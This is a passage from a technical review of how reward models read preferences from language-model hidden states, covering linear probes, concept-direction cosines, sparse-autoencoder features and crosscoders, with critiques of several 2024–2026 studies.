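| Captions with one altered word | Head | 82.0 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Curated preference pairs | Head | 55.1 | 57.7 | 67.2 |
| Curated preference pairs | Whole network | 63.7 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

The 11 points that unfreezing added on curated pairs brought the network to 68.6% on Multimodal RewardBench, about level with the frozen head trained on altered captions. (The figure of 61.3% in the paper's main text is the score on the five narrower categories, where the gain was seven points.)

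The held-out column matters most for the views about preference. Poor transfer can't explain the frozen head's 55.1%, because these test pairs come from the same collection as the training pairs. The head also had enough training time, since it saw each pair about 14 times. A linear rule on this layer of the 2B network could detect a single wrong word in a caption quite well but could barely predict which of two ordinary replies had won. Training the network improved that prediction considerably. This fits the building view, and it suggests that the head did well on altered captions because they were easier to distinguish.

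The 32B network also did better as a judge than its own linear head, by 4.7 points on MMRB2. Galatolo and Beloucif's larger text models showed the same pattern on the datasets with GPT-4 labels. Judging takes more computation, though, because the network has to write a verdict for each order of the two replies, whereas the head needs only one pass per reply.

### Continuations of web text as preferences

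The idea of doing without labels came from a text-only study, *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers split passages of mathematical web text, treated the first part as a prompt and the second as the preferred reply, and used the continuations of other passages as rejected replies. Two of their four starting models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, are purely pretrained. The other two are instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

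Fan and colleagues' method raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points over the same network with an untrained head, after training on 11 million tokens, or about a hundred books' worth of text. The training text was about mathematics, where the gain was 16.1 points, but accuracy on safety also rose by 5.4 points. They suggest that much of the supervision usually credited to human preferences may already be latent in large text collections.

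The result is encouraging for the selection view, with some reservations. Training updates the whole reward model, not just its head, so the result does not come from a linear head on frozen features. The reported gains are peaks from the training run, and choosing those peaks by benchmark score inflates them. Accuracy is also modest. The reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 36.2% on a benchmark where most questions offer four replies, so guessing would score about 25%. The one built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 57.0%, but that network had already been trained to answer requests.

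The choice of comparisons mattered here too. When Fan and colleagues cut passages only at the ends of sentences, the gain shrank from 7.7 points to 0.8. They think this left batches of unrelated passages, whose continuations are easy to reject. When passages could be cut anywhere, many of the rejected continuations came from the same document as the prompt, so the model had to detect finer differences.

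Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with the Qwen2.5-7B reward model raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 26.8% to 42.0%. In the control, the reward came from an untrained, random head on the same network, and accuracy still rose to 39.9%. Only about two of the 15 points therefore depended on what the reward model had learned from web text.

### Why token probabilities generalise differently

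DPO, which has no reward head, scores a reply by how much training has raised its probability:

r = β·log(π(reply) / π₀(reply))

Here π is the model after training, π₀ is the model before it, and β is a constant. One can train this reward on the same pairs with the same loss as a linear head, but it tends to do worse on new replies. Razin and colleagues investigated why.

Their analysis holds the hidden states fixed. For a linear head, one training step of size η on a pair changes the score of some other reply, with hidden state h, by

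η·(1 − σ(Δ))·h·(h⁺ − h⁻)

where Δ is again the score difference on the training pair. The other reply's words matter only through h. If a paraphrase of the preferred reply has nearly the same hidden state, its score changes by nearly the same amount.

When the score comes from token probabilities, the effect of training depends on the exact words. The change in score is a sum over every combination of a token in the new reply with a token in the training pair. Each term multiplies the similarity of the hidden states at those two positions by a coefficient, which is positive if the tokens are the same but can be negative if they differ. It can be negative because the probabilities at each position sum to one, so training that makes "Yes" likelier at the start of a reply can make "Sure" less likely there, even though the two mean the same.

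In a simplified case with one-token replies, Razin and colleagues prove that the token-based reward stays at exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from training, however good the hidden states are. With enough training, a linear head correctly ranks every pair that the max-margin direction ranks correctly.

They then trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four wordings of each. Both reached 100% accuracy on those wordings, but on paraphrases the linear-head models stayed at 100% while the token-based ones fell to about 2%. The networks were trained along with the heads, but Razin and colleagues also tested the max-margin direction from their theorem. It separated about 97% of the paraphrased pairs in purely pretrained models and all of them in instruction-tuned ones. Text prediction alone therefore makes agreement almost linearly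 readable, though agreement is much simpler than the quality of a reply.

On UltraFeedback, across six instruction-tuned models, reward models with a linear head averaged 75.2% accuracy on held-out pairs, and those using token probabilities averaged 64.6%. When GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the replies, the scores were 66.5% and 60.2%. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the linear heads scored lower, at 62.1% against 72.0%. Razin and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A linear head is thus more reliable when the wording of a reply changes, but that doesn't always make it more accurate on an unfamiliar subject.

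### Small scorers on stored hidden states

If the network stays frozen, researchers can store its hidden states once and train any number of scorers on them. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) recommends this as a way to do reward model research with little compute. With 10,000 examples, one of its scorers trained in eight seconds on a CPU, while fine-tuning Gemma-2B with LoRA took well over an hour on a GPU.

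The scorers are a small neural network and a collection of decision trees, so the results don't test linear encoding directly. The researchers used existing reward models instead of people to label the data, so that they could control how many labels were wrong. They took prompts from HH-RLHF and stored hidden states from Gemma-2B, a name that normally refers to the purely pretrained version.

On harmlessness, the small scorers matched the fine-tuned network throughout. On helpfulness, they did as well or better when labels were few or very noisy, but the fine-tuned network improved more and overtook them as labels became cleaner and more numerous. Yang and colleagues' frozen and trained classifiers had shown a similar dependence on the amount of data. The contrast between the two tasks is new, and plausibly arises because a refusal is easy to recognise in hidden states, whereas helpfulness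 depends on many details of the request.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report much higher accuracy in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, but for a different target. Their method, SWIFT, predicts whether a model's worked solution reaches the correct answer, not whether people prefer it. In a preliminary test, they averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over each solution to a competition mathematics problem and trained a linear classifier on the averages. It distinguished correct from incorrect solutions about 80% of the time at every layer.

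Some of that 80% may come from recognising hard problems, which the model usually gets wrong, rather than from judging the solutions. This can't raise a preference probe's accuracy, because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt. Choosing among several solutions to one problem is therefore a fairer comparison, and SWIFT does well there too. It uses two linear maps to compute a score and a weight for each token, then takes the weighted average of the scores, which makes it nearly but not quite linear. Given 64 attempts at each problem, it chose a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 47.2% for a single attempt. A seven-billion-parameter reward model that Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same kind of solutions chose a correct one 50.2% of the time.

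SWIFT reads the hidden states of the model that generated the solution, while the fine-tuned reward model receives only the finished text. Part of SWIFT's advantage may therefore come from signs of the generating model's uncertainty, which a reward model built on a different network wouldn't have. Layer depth also mattered less than it had for captions, since a version that read four of the 32 layers did almost exactly as well as one that read them all. These results are good evidence that correctness is close to linearly readable in an instruction-tuned model. They don't carry over directly to the choices in HH-RLHF, where many pairs have no correct answer and people weigh tone, tact and caution as well as facts.

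## What the reward direction lines up with

A reward direction w is a list of a few thousand numbers that mean nothing individually. Pair accuracy measures how often w ranks replies correctly, but not whether it tracks helpfulness, length, politeness or some mixture. Researchers have mostly tried to interpret w in fully trained reward models, so their findings describe the direction after preference training, not what the model encodes from pretraining alone.

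One method compares w with the direction of a named concept. To find a direction for formality, for example, one takes pairs of replies that differ in formality, subtracts the hidden state of the informal reply from that of the formal one, and averages over the pairs. This gives a vector v, whose cosine with w is

cos(w, v) = w·v / (|w|·|v|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

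A second method projects the hidden states of every layer onto w. It adapts the logit lens, which applies a language model's output layer to earlier hidden states to see which word already scores highest. For a preference pair, the method computes w·h⁺ − w·h⁻ after each layer and tracks how the gap grows.

A sparse autoencoder offers a finer breakdown. If it rewrites the final hidden state with dictionary directions u₁, u₂ and so on, at strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, the score is approximately

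r ≈ f₁(w·u₁) + f₂(w·u₂) + … + constant

so w·u₁ is the amount that one unit of the first feature adds to the score.

### Concept directions in two reward models

Nadaf's reward-lens, a software library released in April 2026, implements all three methods. Nadaf ran the first two on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, and left the sparse autoencoder for later. The concept study covered six traits and included a steering test, which adds a multiple of v to the hidden state and measures how much the score rises per unit added (the slope).

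| Concept | Cosine, Skywork | Slope, Skywork | Slope ÷ cosine, Skywork | Cosine, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 |

Skywork's cosines are far from chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average cosine of zero with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, and the cosine for agreement, 0.34, is about 22 times that. But the share of w's squared length that lies along v is the square of the cosine, which for agreement is about 12%. The remaining 88% lies in other directions, so Nadaf's description of Skywork's reward signal as containing a near-pure linear copy of the agreement direction is too strong.

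Random directions are also an easy benchmark. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so almost any systematic difference between two sets of texts may have a sizeable cosine with a vector trained on the same hidden states. A harder benchmark would be directions for concepts unrelated to quality, such as the difference between replies about football and replies about cooking.

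The hedging and confidence directions both have positive cosines with w, in Skywork and in ArmoRM. Hedged and confident wording are roughly opposites, so the cosines would be expected to have opposite signs if the directions captured only those traits. The simplest explanation is that the positive examples for different concepts have something else in common, such as being fuller or better written, and that w partly reflects it.

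### How much the concepts overlap

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same Skywork model, shows the overlap much more clearly. For the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote contrasting pairs of replies for eleven concepts. The concepts' cosines with Skywork's reward direction ranged from 0.49 for helpfulness and 0.46 for factuality down to −0.39 for repetition and −0.40 for sycophancy. Confidence was at 0.25, close to Nadaf's 0.26, but helpfulness was well above Nadaf's 0.29.

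The eleven concepts must overlap, because the squared cosines of their directions with w add up to 1.66. The sum couldn't exceed 1 if the directions were all at right angles to one another. Eldagla and colleagues measured the overlap directly and found that the directions vary about as much as three and a half independent ones would. The directions for safety and for values were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98.

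Much of the pattern seems to reflect general quality, which a reward direction should track. Helpfulness, factuality and safety have positive cosines, while repetition and sycophancy have negative ones. Creativity, at −0.38, does not obviously fit. If most of the agreement direction's cosine comes from a general component, the 0.34 is not good evidence that Skywork rewards agreement in particular.

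Concept directions also depend on which model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues gave a second language model the same prompts for six of the concepts. The directions from the two models' examples had a cosine of 0.95 for creativity, 0.78 for fluency and −0.25 for repetition, so the two repetition directions were partly opposed. Sampling noise can't explain this, because directions from two halves of one model's examples had cosines of 0.85 or more. Both sets of repetition examples were correct on inspection. The sign of a concept's cosine with w can therefore depend on which model wrote the examples, which matters for any claim that a reward model rewards or penalises a trait.

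### Why the steering test adds little

Nadaf treats the steering test as causal evidence and Skywork's straight-line responses as a strong sign that each concept is locally a linear direction. The table's fourth column suggests otherwise, because the slope is nearly the same multiple of the cosine for all six concepts.

That is what simple arithmetic predicts if one adds v to the final layer. The reward head is linear, so adding α·v, where v has length 1, changes the score by

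α·(w·v) = α·|w|·cos(w, v)

The response is a straight line whatever v represents, and its slope divided by the cosine is always |w|. Skywork rescales the final hidden state before applying the head, which changes the constant but hardly affects the pattern. The library adds v at the final layer by default, and the near-constant ratio suggests that Nadaf used this setting. If so, the slopes contain almost no information beyond the cosines. Adding v at an earlier layer would be a real test, because the later layers would have to process the change.

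ArmoRM has no single reward direction, so the library uses an average instead. This averaging is probably why ArmoRM's ratio varies from 0.05 to 0.10, and it may also be why none of its cosines exceeds 0.08 in absolute value.

Since v is an average difference between hidden states, w·v is, apart from scaling, the average score gap between the positive and negative examples. A positive cosine for verbosity therefore means only that Skywork scored the verbose examples higher on average. In a separate test, Nadaf gave Skywork short and long replies with the same content, and it scored the long ones lower. It also scored confident wording below hedged wording, although the confidence direction has a positive cosine with w. These tests used two or three pairs each, too few to establish what Skywork rewards, but they are consistent with the suspicion that the concept examples differed in more than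 the named trait.

### Right angles that hide agreement

Small cosines are as hard to interpret as large ones, because even random concepts are nearly at right angles in high dimensions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this observation weakened the evidence of some researchers, who had taken right angles between the directions of unrelated concepts as a sign of how language models organise meaning.

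Two reward directions can also be at right angles and still rank replies similarly. Suppose hidden states have two independent entries, with standard deviations across replies of 10 and 1. The directions (1, 5) and (5, −1) have a cosine of zero, but the scores they give correlate at 0.89 because both depend mostly on the first entry.

Something similar happens in Skywork. Eldagla and colleagues froze the network and trained a new linear head on the choices of PRISM's participants. The new head's direction had a cosine of only 0.012 with the original's, less than is typical for random directions, yet the two heads' scores correlated at 0.63. The new head ranked 63.3% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 59.0% for the original.

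The method of calculating a direction also matters, since two directions from the same preferences and hidden states aligned quite differently with w. The plain average of PRISM's difference vectors had a cosine of 0.43 with Skywork's head and ranked 59.1% of pairs correctly. The average shows how hidden states shift from rejected to preferred replies, while a trained head must also give little weight to directions in which replies vary for other reasons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction in which a network represents a feature can be nearly perpendicular to the direction that reads it out.

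A better comparison accounts for how hidden states vary. For language models, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) adjusts the cosine for the covariance of the output layer's word vectors. The corresponding adjustment for reward heads uses the covariance of the hidden states and gives the correlation between the two heads' scores. Studies of whether a reward model reuses a direction from pretraining should therefore report this correlation alongside the cosine.

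### Where in the network the gap forms

Nadaf used the projection method to find the depth at which the gap along w first reached half its final size. In Skywork, this happened about 90% of the way through the network, around layer 29 of 32, and the depth was nearly the same for pairs about helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In ArmoRM, the averages ranged from 64% to 78%, with large differences between individual pairs. Nadaf considers the Skywork result consistent with a single preference mechanism that forms near the network's output.

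The result shows the layer at which the gap appears along w, but the network may have computed which reply is better much earlier and represented it along other directions. Galatolo and Beloucif's probes, which learn a separate direction for every layer, were most accurate near the middle of Qwen 3 0.6B. Training such probes on each layer of Skywork would show whether it also represents this information well before layer 29.

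Splitting the final score into contributions from each part of the network also points to the last layers. In both Skywork and ArmoRM, the final layer's feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each quality. But these contributions did not predict how the score changed when Nadaf swapped a component's output between the two replies, a method known as patching. In one helpfulness pair, Skywork's last feed-forward block contributed 5.6 points to the score gap, the most of any component, yet swapping its output had almost no effect. Swapping the first layer's feed-forward output changed the score by 30.3 points.

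That second figure is suspiciously large. The scores of the two replies in Skywork's helpfulness pairs differ by 6.4 points on average, and cleanly swapping the good reply's features for the bad one's should change the score by about that much. But the library copies outputs position by position, and the two replies have different words at each position, so swapping the first layer's output probably gives later layers a jumble of both texts. Patching then measures how badly the jumble disrupts the network as well as where the preference lies. Each correlation between contributions and patching effects also comes from a single pair, with three pairs per model. The mismatch appears in all six tests, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

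### Features that raise and lower the score

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Smith and Brinkmann, 2024) analyzes a reward model built on the pretrained model GPT-J (about six billion parameters) and trained on HH-RLHF. Smith and Brinkmann trained sparse autoencoders with 32,000 features on six of the reward model's layers. They used an approximation to find the 300 features likely to matter most, then removed these one at a time to measure the effect on the score.

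Many of the features looked sensible, including ones for correct grammar and for staying on topic. Others were crude, such as features for web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know", which lowered the score, and features for thanks and for conceding an error, which raised it. The reward model gave a correct answer about France's capital a higher score when someone added "Thank you. No problem!" to it. It also gave higher scores to replies that told mistaken users they were right.

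Removing the relevant features usually closed only part of the score gap, so each heuristic probably involved other features. Smith and Brinkmann also searched only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, which favours crude features over subtle ones, and the reward model was weak. Still, a general sense of quality learned in pretraining would be unlikely to penalise web addresses. The penalty more likely comes from the comparisons in HH-RLHF, which is consistent with how strongly the training pairs determine a head's direction.

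More recent studies use sparse autoencoders for different purposes. In *SAFER*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) look for features behind a reward model's safety judgements. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* isolates features that predict preference but change when someone paraphrases a reply. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds autoencoder features into the reward model so that users can change what it rewards by editing the weights of the model's head.

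### Pushing a model along a preference direction

Adding a preference direction to a model's hidden states while it generates text is a stronger test than adding it just before a linear head, because the effect depends on how the model processes the change. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, did this with a method they call PaLRS. They used 100 preference pairs in which the preferred answers were better solutions to mathematics or coding problems, and subtracted the average hidden state of the rejected answers from that of the preferred ones. They then added a multiple of this direction at one layer during generation, without changing any weights.

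All five models tested improved on the target task. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 72% to 82% and Mistral 7B Instruct from 45% to 53%. On a coding benchmark, Llama went from 78% to 80% and Mistral from 15% to 23%. The steered models also did better than models trained with DPO on the same 100 pairs, though DPO normally uses thousands. Steering too strongly made every model worse.

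The directions evidently improve these models' performance, but it is less clear that they represent preference. For OLMo 2 7B, the direction from coding pairs improved mathematics slightly more than the direction from mathematics pairs did (78% against 77%, up from 75%). La Cava and Tagarelli also chose among candidate directions by how strongly each lined up with the average hidden state of preferred answers, which favours what most answers have in common over what separates good answers from bad ones. They report results for the best settings they found, so a useful control would be a random direction of the same length with its strength tuned just as carefully.

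All five models are instruction-tuned, and the preferences are about correctness, so PaLRS can't show whether a purely pretrained model has a usable direction for what people like in an ordinary reply.

### Many heads from one set of hidden states

The interpretations so far assume a single w. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that one direction is not enough. They computed difference vectors for 550,000 preference pairs on a frozen network and used the first 100 principal components of these vectors, which are orthogonal, as separate reward heads.

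They justify this by arguing that the Bradley–Terry loss leads to a principal component as well, but the derivation doesn't work. When the scores are small, the condition for the best w is approximately

λw = ½m − ¼Sw

where m is the average difference vector, λ is again the strength of the penalty, and S records how much difference vectors vary in each direction. Luo and colleagues set m to zero and treat the number in front of Sw as positive, which makes w a principal component. The number is −¼, and with m at zero the only solution is w = 0. This makes sense, since a head has nothing to learn if preferred replies don't differ from rejected ones on average.

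If m is kept, the weight on a principal component is

2m₁ / (s₁ + 4λ)

where m₁ is the average difference along that component and s₁ its average squared difference. For a given m₁, then, the more replies vary along a component, the less weight preference learning gives it. Principal component analysis, by contrast, ranks components by their variation. It also ignores the labels, because swapping the preferred and rejected replies turns d into −d and leaves S unchanged. So the method finds the main ways in which two replies to a prompt differ, and needs labels only to decide which differences people like.

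The heads can still be useful. Luo and colleagues combined them by giving more weight to heads that did well on a few labelled pairs from each test category. They used 15 pairs per category for RewardBench and 5 for RPR, a test of replies against stated criteria such as humour or scientific rigour. The table compares the result with one trained head and with 100 random heads combined in the same way. Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM are fully trained reward models, and gemma-2-9b-it is instruction-tuned.

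| Frozen network | Test | One trained head (%) | Random heads (%) | Principal components (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Gemma-2B-RM | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RewardBench | 87.1 | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RPR | 84.4 | 82.3 | 93.1 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |

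Principal components score highest in every row, but this method used labels from the test category and the single trained head did not. On Gemma-2B-RM, principal components gained 18.6 points over the single head on RPR, while random heads with the same labels gained 13.4. On the instruction-tuned network, random heads did badly on RPR, but principal components still scored five points higher than the single head.

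The clearest evidence for separate directions comes from individual heads. On Gemma-2B-RM, one head ranked 96.4% of the humour pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for the trained head. Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 heads on the test data, which inflates the figure. But with around 80 pairs per category, the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score only about 64%, so luck can't explain 96.4%. A different head was best at narrative quality. The hidden states therefore encode several preferences that a linear head can read separately, and a single w has to trade them off against each other.

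In the two trained reward models, the first principal component alone did about as well on RewardBench as the trained head (73.5% against 73.3% on Gemma-2B-RM). Luo and colleagues take this as support for the link between principal components and preference learning, but training is a simpler explanation. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes preferred and rejected replies apart along w, so in a finished reward model, w is likely to be close to the direction in which replies differ most. This fits Nadaf's results for Skywork, where the directions for four qualities (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity) had cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 with one another. A dominant shared direction in a network trained to produce one score is therefore weak evidence that the pretrained model had one.

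### Whether different people need different directions

Criteria such as humour and scientific rigour differ by design, whereas people who disagree may still want mostly the same things. *What's In My Human Feedback?* finds a small number of features that people can interpret in each of seven preference datasets, but a population could share the same weights for all of them. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by giving each person u a reward direction

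w_u = p + q_u

where p is the same for everyone and q_u is that person's deviation from it. They trained both parts on Skywork's frozen hidden states, using PRISM and a second dataset, Community Alignment, from which they took 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each.

The shared direction predicted choices about as well alone as with a separate q_u for each person. On Community Alignment, it was about three points more accurate than Skywork's own head, and setting every q_u to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. A q_u learned for a new person from 5 to 50 pairs never beat the shared direction, and with five pairs it was 1.2 points worse. On PRISM, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than another person's did.

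The method can find personal directions when they are strong enough. With artificial users whose tastes often conflicted, a user's own direction was 40 points more accurate than someone else's. Planting two opposing preferences in PRISM's difference vectors raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. But the planted signal was half the size of a typical difference vector, so individual differences could easily exist but be too weak to detect, especially in PRISM, which has far fewer pairs per person.

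Shared directions from two separate halves of the Community Alignment users had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92 and they were almost equally accurate. The direction from PRISM, a different dataset, ranked 59.8% of Community Alignment's pairs correctly, compared with 70.5% for Community Alignment's own direction and 63.6% for Skywork's head. So the claim that one preference direction works across datasets fails here on accuracy, the more forgiving test, as well as on cosine.

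Software errors can easily create false results in this kind of work. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for LoRe, an earlier method of personalising reward models, wrongly used part of the last transformer layer as the reward head and formatted preferred and rejected replies differently. After they fixed the formatting, LoRe's accuracy dropped from about 98% to 59%.

Preference training may remove some of the differences between people's preferences from a model's hidden states. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped PRISM's conversations by participants' location and age and compared the average hidden states of preferred and rejected replies. In the pretrained models, the two averages were clearly separated. After standard instruction tuning and preference training, the distance between them was much smaller or had vanished. On HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Nectar, by contrast, training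 tended to increase it. They conclude that aligning a model with one set of preferences can erase others from its hidden states, which would make the model a poor judge for people whose tastes differ from the majority's.

If Galatolo and Beloucif are right, pretrained models contain several preference directions, and standard training keeps only those that match its labels. But their evidence is a change in distance, illustrated with plots of Llama 3.2 1B, and distance is a poor guide to how well a linear probe can predict the labels. On the standard datasets, the distance grew by up to 40% while probe accuracy changed by about two points at most. The distance on PRISM could shrink just as much without making the labels harder to predict. Galatolo and Beloucif do not report before-and-after probe accuracies for PRISM, which would test this directly.

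They tested a practical application on PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa. They trained a probe on 500 labels from this group, used it to label the rest of PRISM, and trained assistants on the result. In six of eight comparisons (the paper's text reports seven), these assistants gave replies closer to the ones the group preferred than assistants trained on all of the group's real labels did. The measure was similarity between text embeddings, which may reflect style more than preference.

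The PRISM result also affects how to interpret Eldagla and colleagues' failure to find personal directions in Skywork, which had already been through instruction tuning and reward-model training. If such training erases minority preferences, it may have removed those directions, and the same decomposition might find them in the purely pretrained Llama 3.1 8B.

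## What preference training changes inside the network

Unfreezing the network improves accuracy, which suggests that preference training changes the network's features as well as finding a direction among them. The improvement doesn't show whether training built new features, strengthened existing ones, or only moved them to where the head could use them.

### Splitting a score into old and new parts

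Some simple algebra makes the question more precise. For one preference pair, let D be the difference vector at the final layer of the original network, and D′ the difference vector at the same layer after training. Let w₀ be a linear probe trained on the original network, and w the reward direction after full training. The trained reward model's score gap for the pair is w·D′, which always splits into

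w·D′ = w₀·D + (w − w₀)·D + w·(D′ − D)

The first term is the gap a probe could read before training. The second is what the new head adds by reweighting the old features, and the third is what the changes to the features add.

Suppose hidden states have two entries, and training changes the head from w₀ = (1, 0) to w = (1, 0.5) and D = (0.5, 1) to D′ = (0.5, 3). The score gap after training is w·D′ = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. A quarter of that gap was readable before training (w₀·D = 0.5), a quarter comes from changing the head ((w − w₀)·D = 0.5), and half comes from changed features (w·(D′ − D) = 1).

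This is an aid to reasoning, not an established measure, and it is easy to read too much into the shares. The "changed" feature in the example existed before training, which tripled its strength. The shares also depend on which update is counted first. If the features are updated before the head, the changed features contribute w₀·(D′ − D) = 0 and the head contributes 1.5, because the old head gave no weight to the entry that grew. Lengthening w also widens every gap without changing any ranking, so w₀ and w must be put on a common scale before they are compared.

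Rotation causes a worse problem. If training only rotated every hidden state by 90 degrees, and the probe with them, then w = (0, 1) and D′ = (−1, 0.5), and the gap would still be 0.5. But the cosine between w₀ and w would be zero, and the decomposition would give 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5, as if two large changes had canceled. The remedy is to find the rotation R that best maps the old hidden states onto the new ones, then compare w with Rw₀ and D′ with RD. In this example, the cosine between w and Rw₀ is 1 and the last two terms of the decomposition are zero.

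One can go further and fit any linear map A from old difference vectors to new ones, so that D′ = AD + E, where E is whatever the map fails to predict. The score gap becomes

w·D′ = (Aᵀw)·D + w·E

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The vector Aᵀw is a direction in the original network. If the first part alone ranked held-out pairs as well as the whole, the trained reward model would be doing nothing that a linear head on the frozen network could not have done. Yang and colleagues' 8.3-point gap between frozen and trained classifiers suggests that, with 400,000 pairs, w·E does a good deal of the work. But E is new only to that layer and token. The information in it may have been elsewhere in the network all along.

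### Reading a reward model with a pretrained dictionary

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder trained on one network to test whether another still uses the same features. If the autoencoder reconstructs the second network's hidden states well, most of their content is probably still encoded the same way. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this test by applying autoencoders trained on the purely pretrained Llama-3.1-8B to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one layer at a time. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 131,072 features.

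The reconstructions were good from layer 0 to layer 9, with a mean squared error between 0.00006 and 0.004. Replacing the hidden states with their reconstructions in these layers moved the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points. For comparison, the two replies in Nadaf's helpfulness pairs differ by 6.4 points on average. Above layer 9, the error grew by orders of magnitude and the change in reward became erratic. Sun and colleagues suggest that the lower layers are largely common to both models, while the higher ones have diverged, probably because of reward-model training. That would fit with Skywork's preference gap forming late.

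Their appendix gives evidence against this explanation. They ran the same autoencoders on the pretrained model and report that the reconstruction error and the number of active features closely match those on the reward model. If the match holds at every depth, the autoencoders reconstruct the pretrained model's activations just as badly above layer 9, and reward training can't be the cause. They present the match as evidence that the features transfer, which is the better interpretation.

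Raw squared error is also a poor way to compare layers because it grows with the size of the hidden states. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* reports autoencoders for SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B that each explain about 94% of the variance, yet their squared errors are 0.0024 and 0.50. The erratic rewards are harder to dismiss, but they have no baseline because the pretrained model has no reward.

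Even a real divergence between Skywork's reward model and the pretrained Llama would be hard to attribute, because the reward model started from the instruction-tuned Llama. The difference would combine the effects of instruction tuning and reward training. One of the six Llama reward models in the study, Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2, started directly from the pretrained network. Two started from the instruction-tuned version, one from a model with supervised tuning, and two from earlier Skywork reward models. Comparing reconstructions of Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 with those of its instruction-tuned counterpart would separate the two effects.

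Good reconstruction also does not prove that training added nothing. If hidden states varied equally across all 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary that completely missed a reward direction would lose only 0.02% of the variance.

### Old features that still move the score

The main experiment in *SteerRM* is better evidence of reuse, because it intervenes on features instead of only reconstructing them. Sun and colleagues generated 500 pairs of identically worded replies, with Markdown formatting (bold type, headings, lists) in only one reply of each pair. They picked the ten dictionary features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, set them to zero inside the reward model, and scored replies again.

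They tested this on RM-Bench, where the "hard" comparisons pair a correct but plain answer with a wrong but well-formatted one, and the "easy" comparisons pair a correct, well-formatted answer with a wrong, plain one. In the "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same formatting.

| Reward model | Features removed | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | none | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
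| Skywork | its own ten | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Started from pretrained Llama | none | 85.5 | 73.3 | 51.0 |
| Started from pretrained Llama | its own ten | 81.3 | 71.8 | 54.4 |
| Started from pretrained Llama | Skywork's ten | 72.4 | 70.1 | 52.3 |

Features that an autoencoder learned from the pretrained network therefore contributed to the scores of finished reward models, including the one that had no prior instruction tuning. Preference training plausibly attached a reward to formatting detectors that already existed, as the selection view predicts. Most of the format features are in layers 1 to 3, whatever the reward model's starting point, and some respond to little more than a double asterisk.

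Editing Skywork's ten features also raised the hard score of all five other Llama reward models, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that the whole family shares such features. But in at least two of them, the normal score fell. The reward model from the Tulu 3 project gained 28.4 points on hard comparisons but lost 10.4 on normal ones, so the edit removed more than a bias towards formatting. The model that started from pretrained Llama gained only 1.3 points and lost 3.2.

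In a smaller test of politeness, using 200 pairs, adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%, a net gain of ten pairs. Formatting and politeness are also easy cases for reusing pretrained features, since any model of web text needs to detect them. Whether a reward model also uses pretrained features to judge correctness or helpfulness is a separate question.

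### How crosscoders tell old features from new ones

A crosscoder compares two networks directly by learning one dictionary for both. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it for this purpose in 2024. For each text it finds a single set of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, but it gives every feature two vectors, one for each network:

old hidden state ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + constant

new hidden state ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + constant

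If a feature's vectors a and b have similar lengths, both networks use it. If a has shrunk to zero, the feature appears to be new. If the two vectors point in different directions, training has changed the feature's direction.
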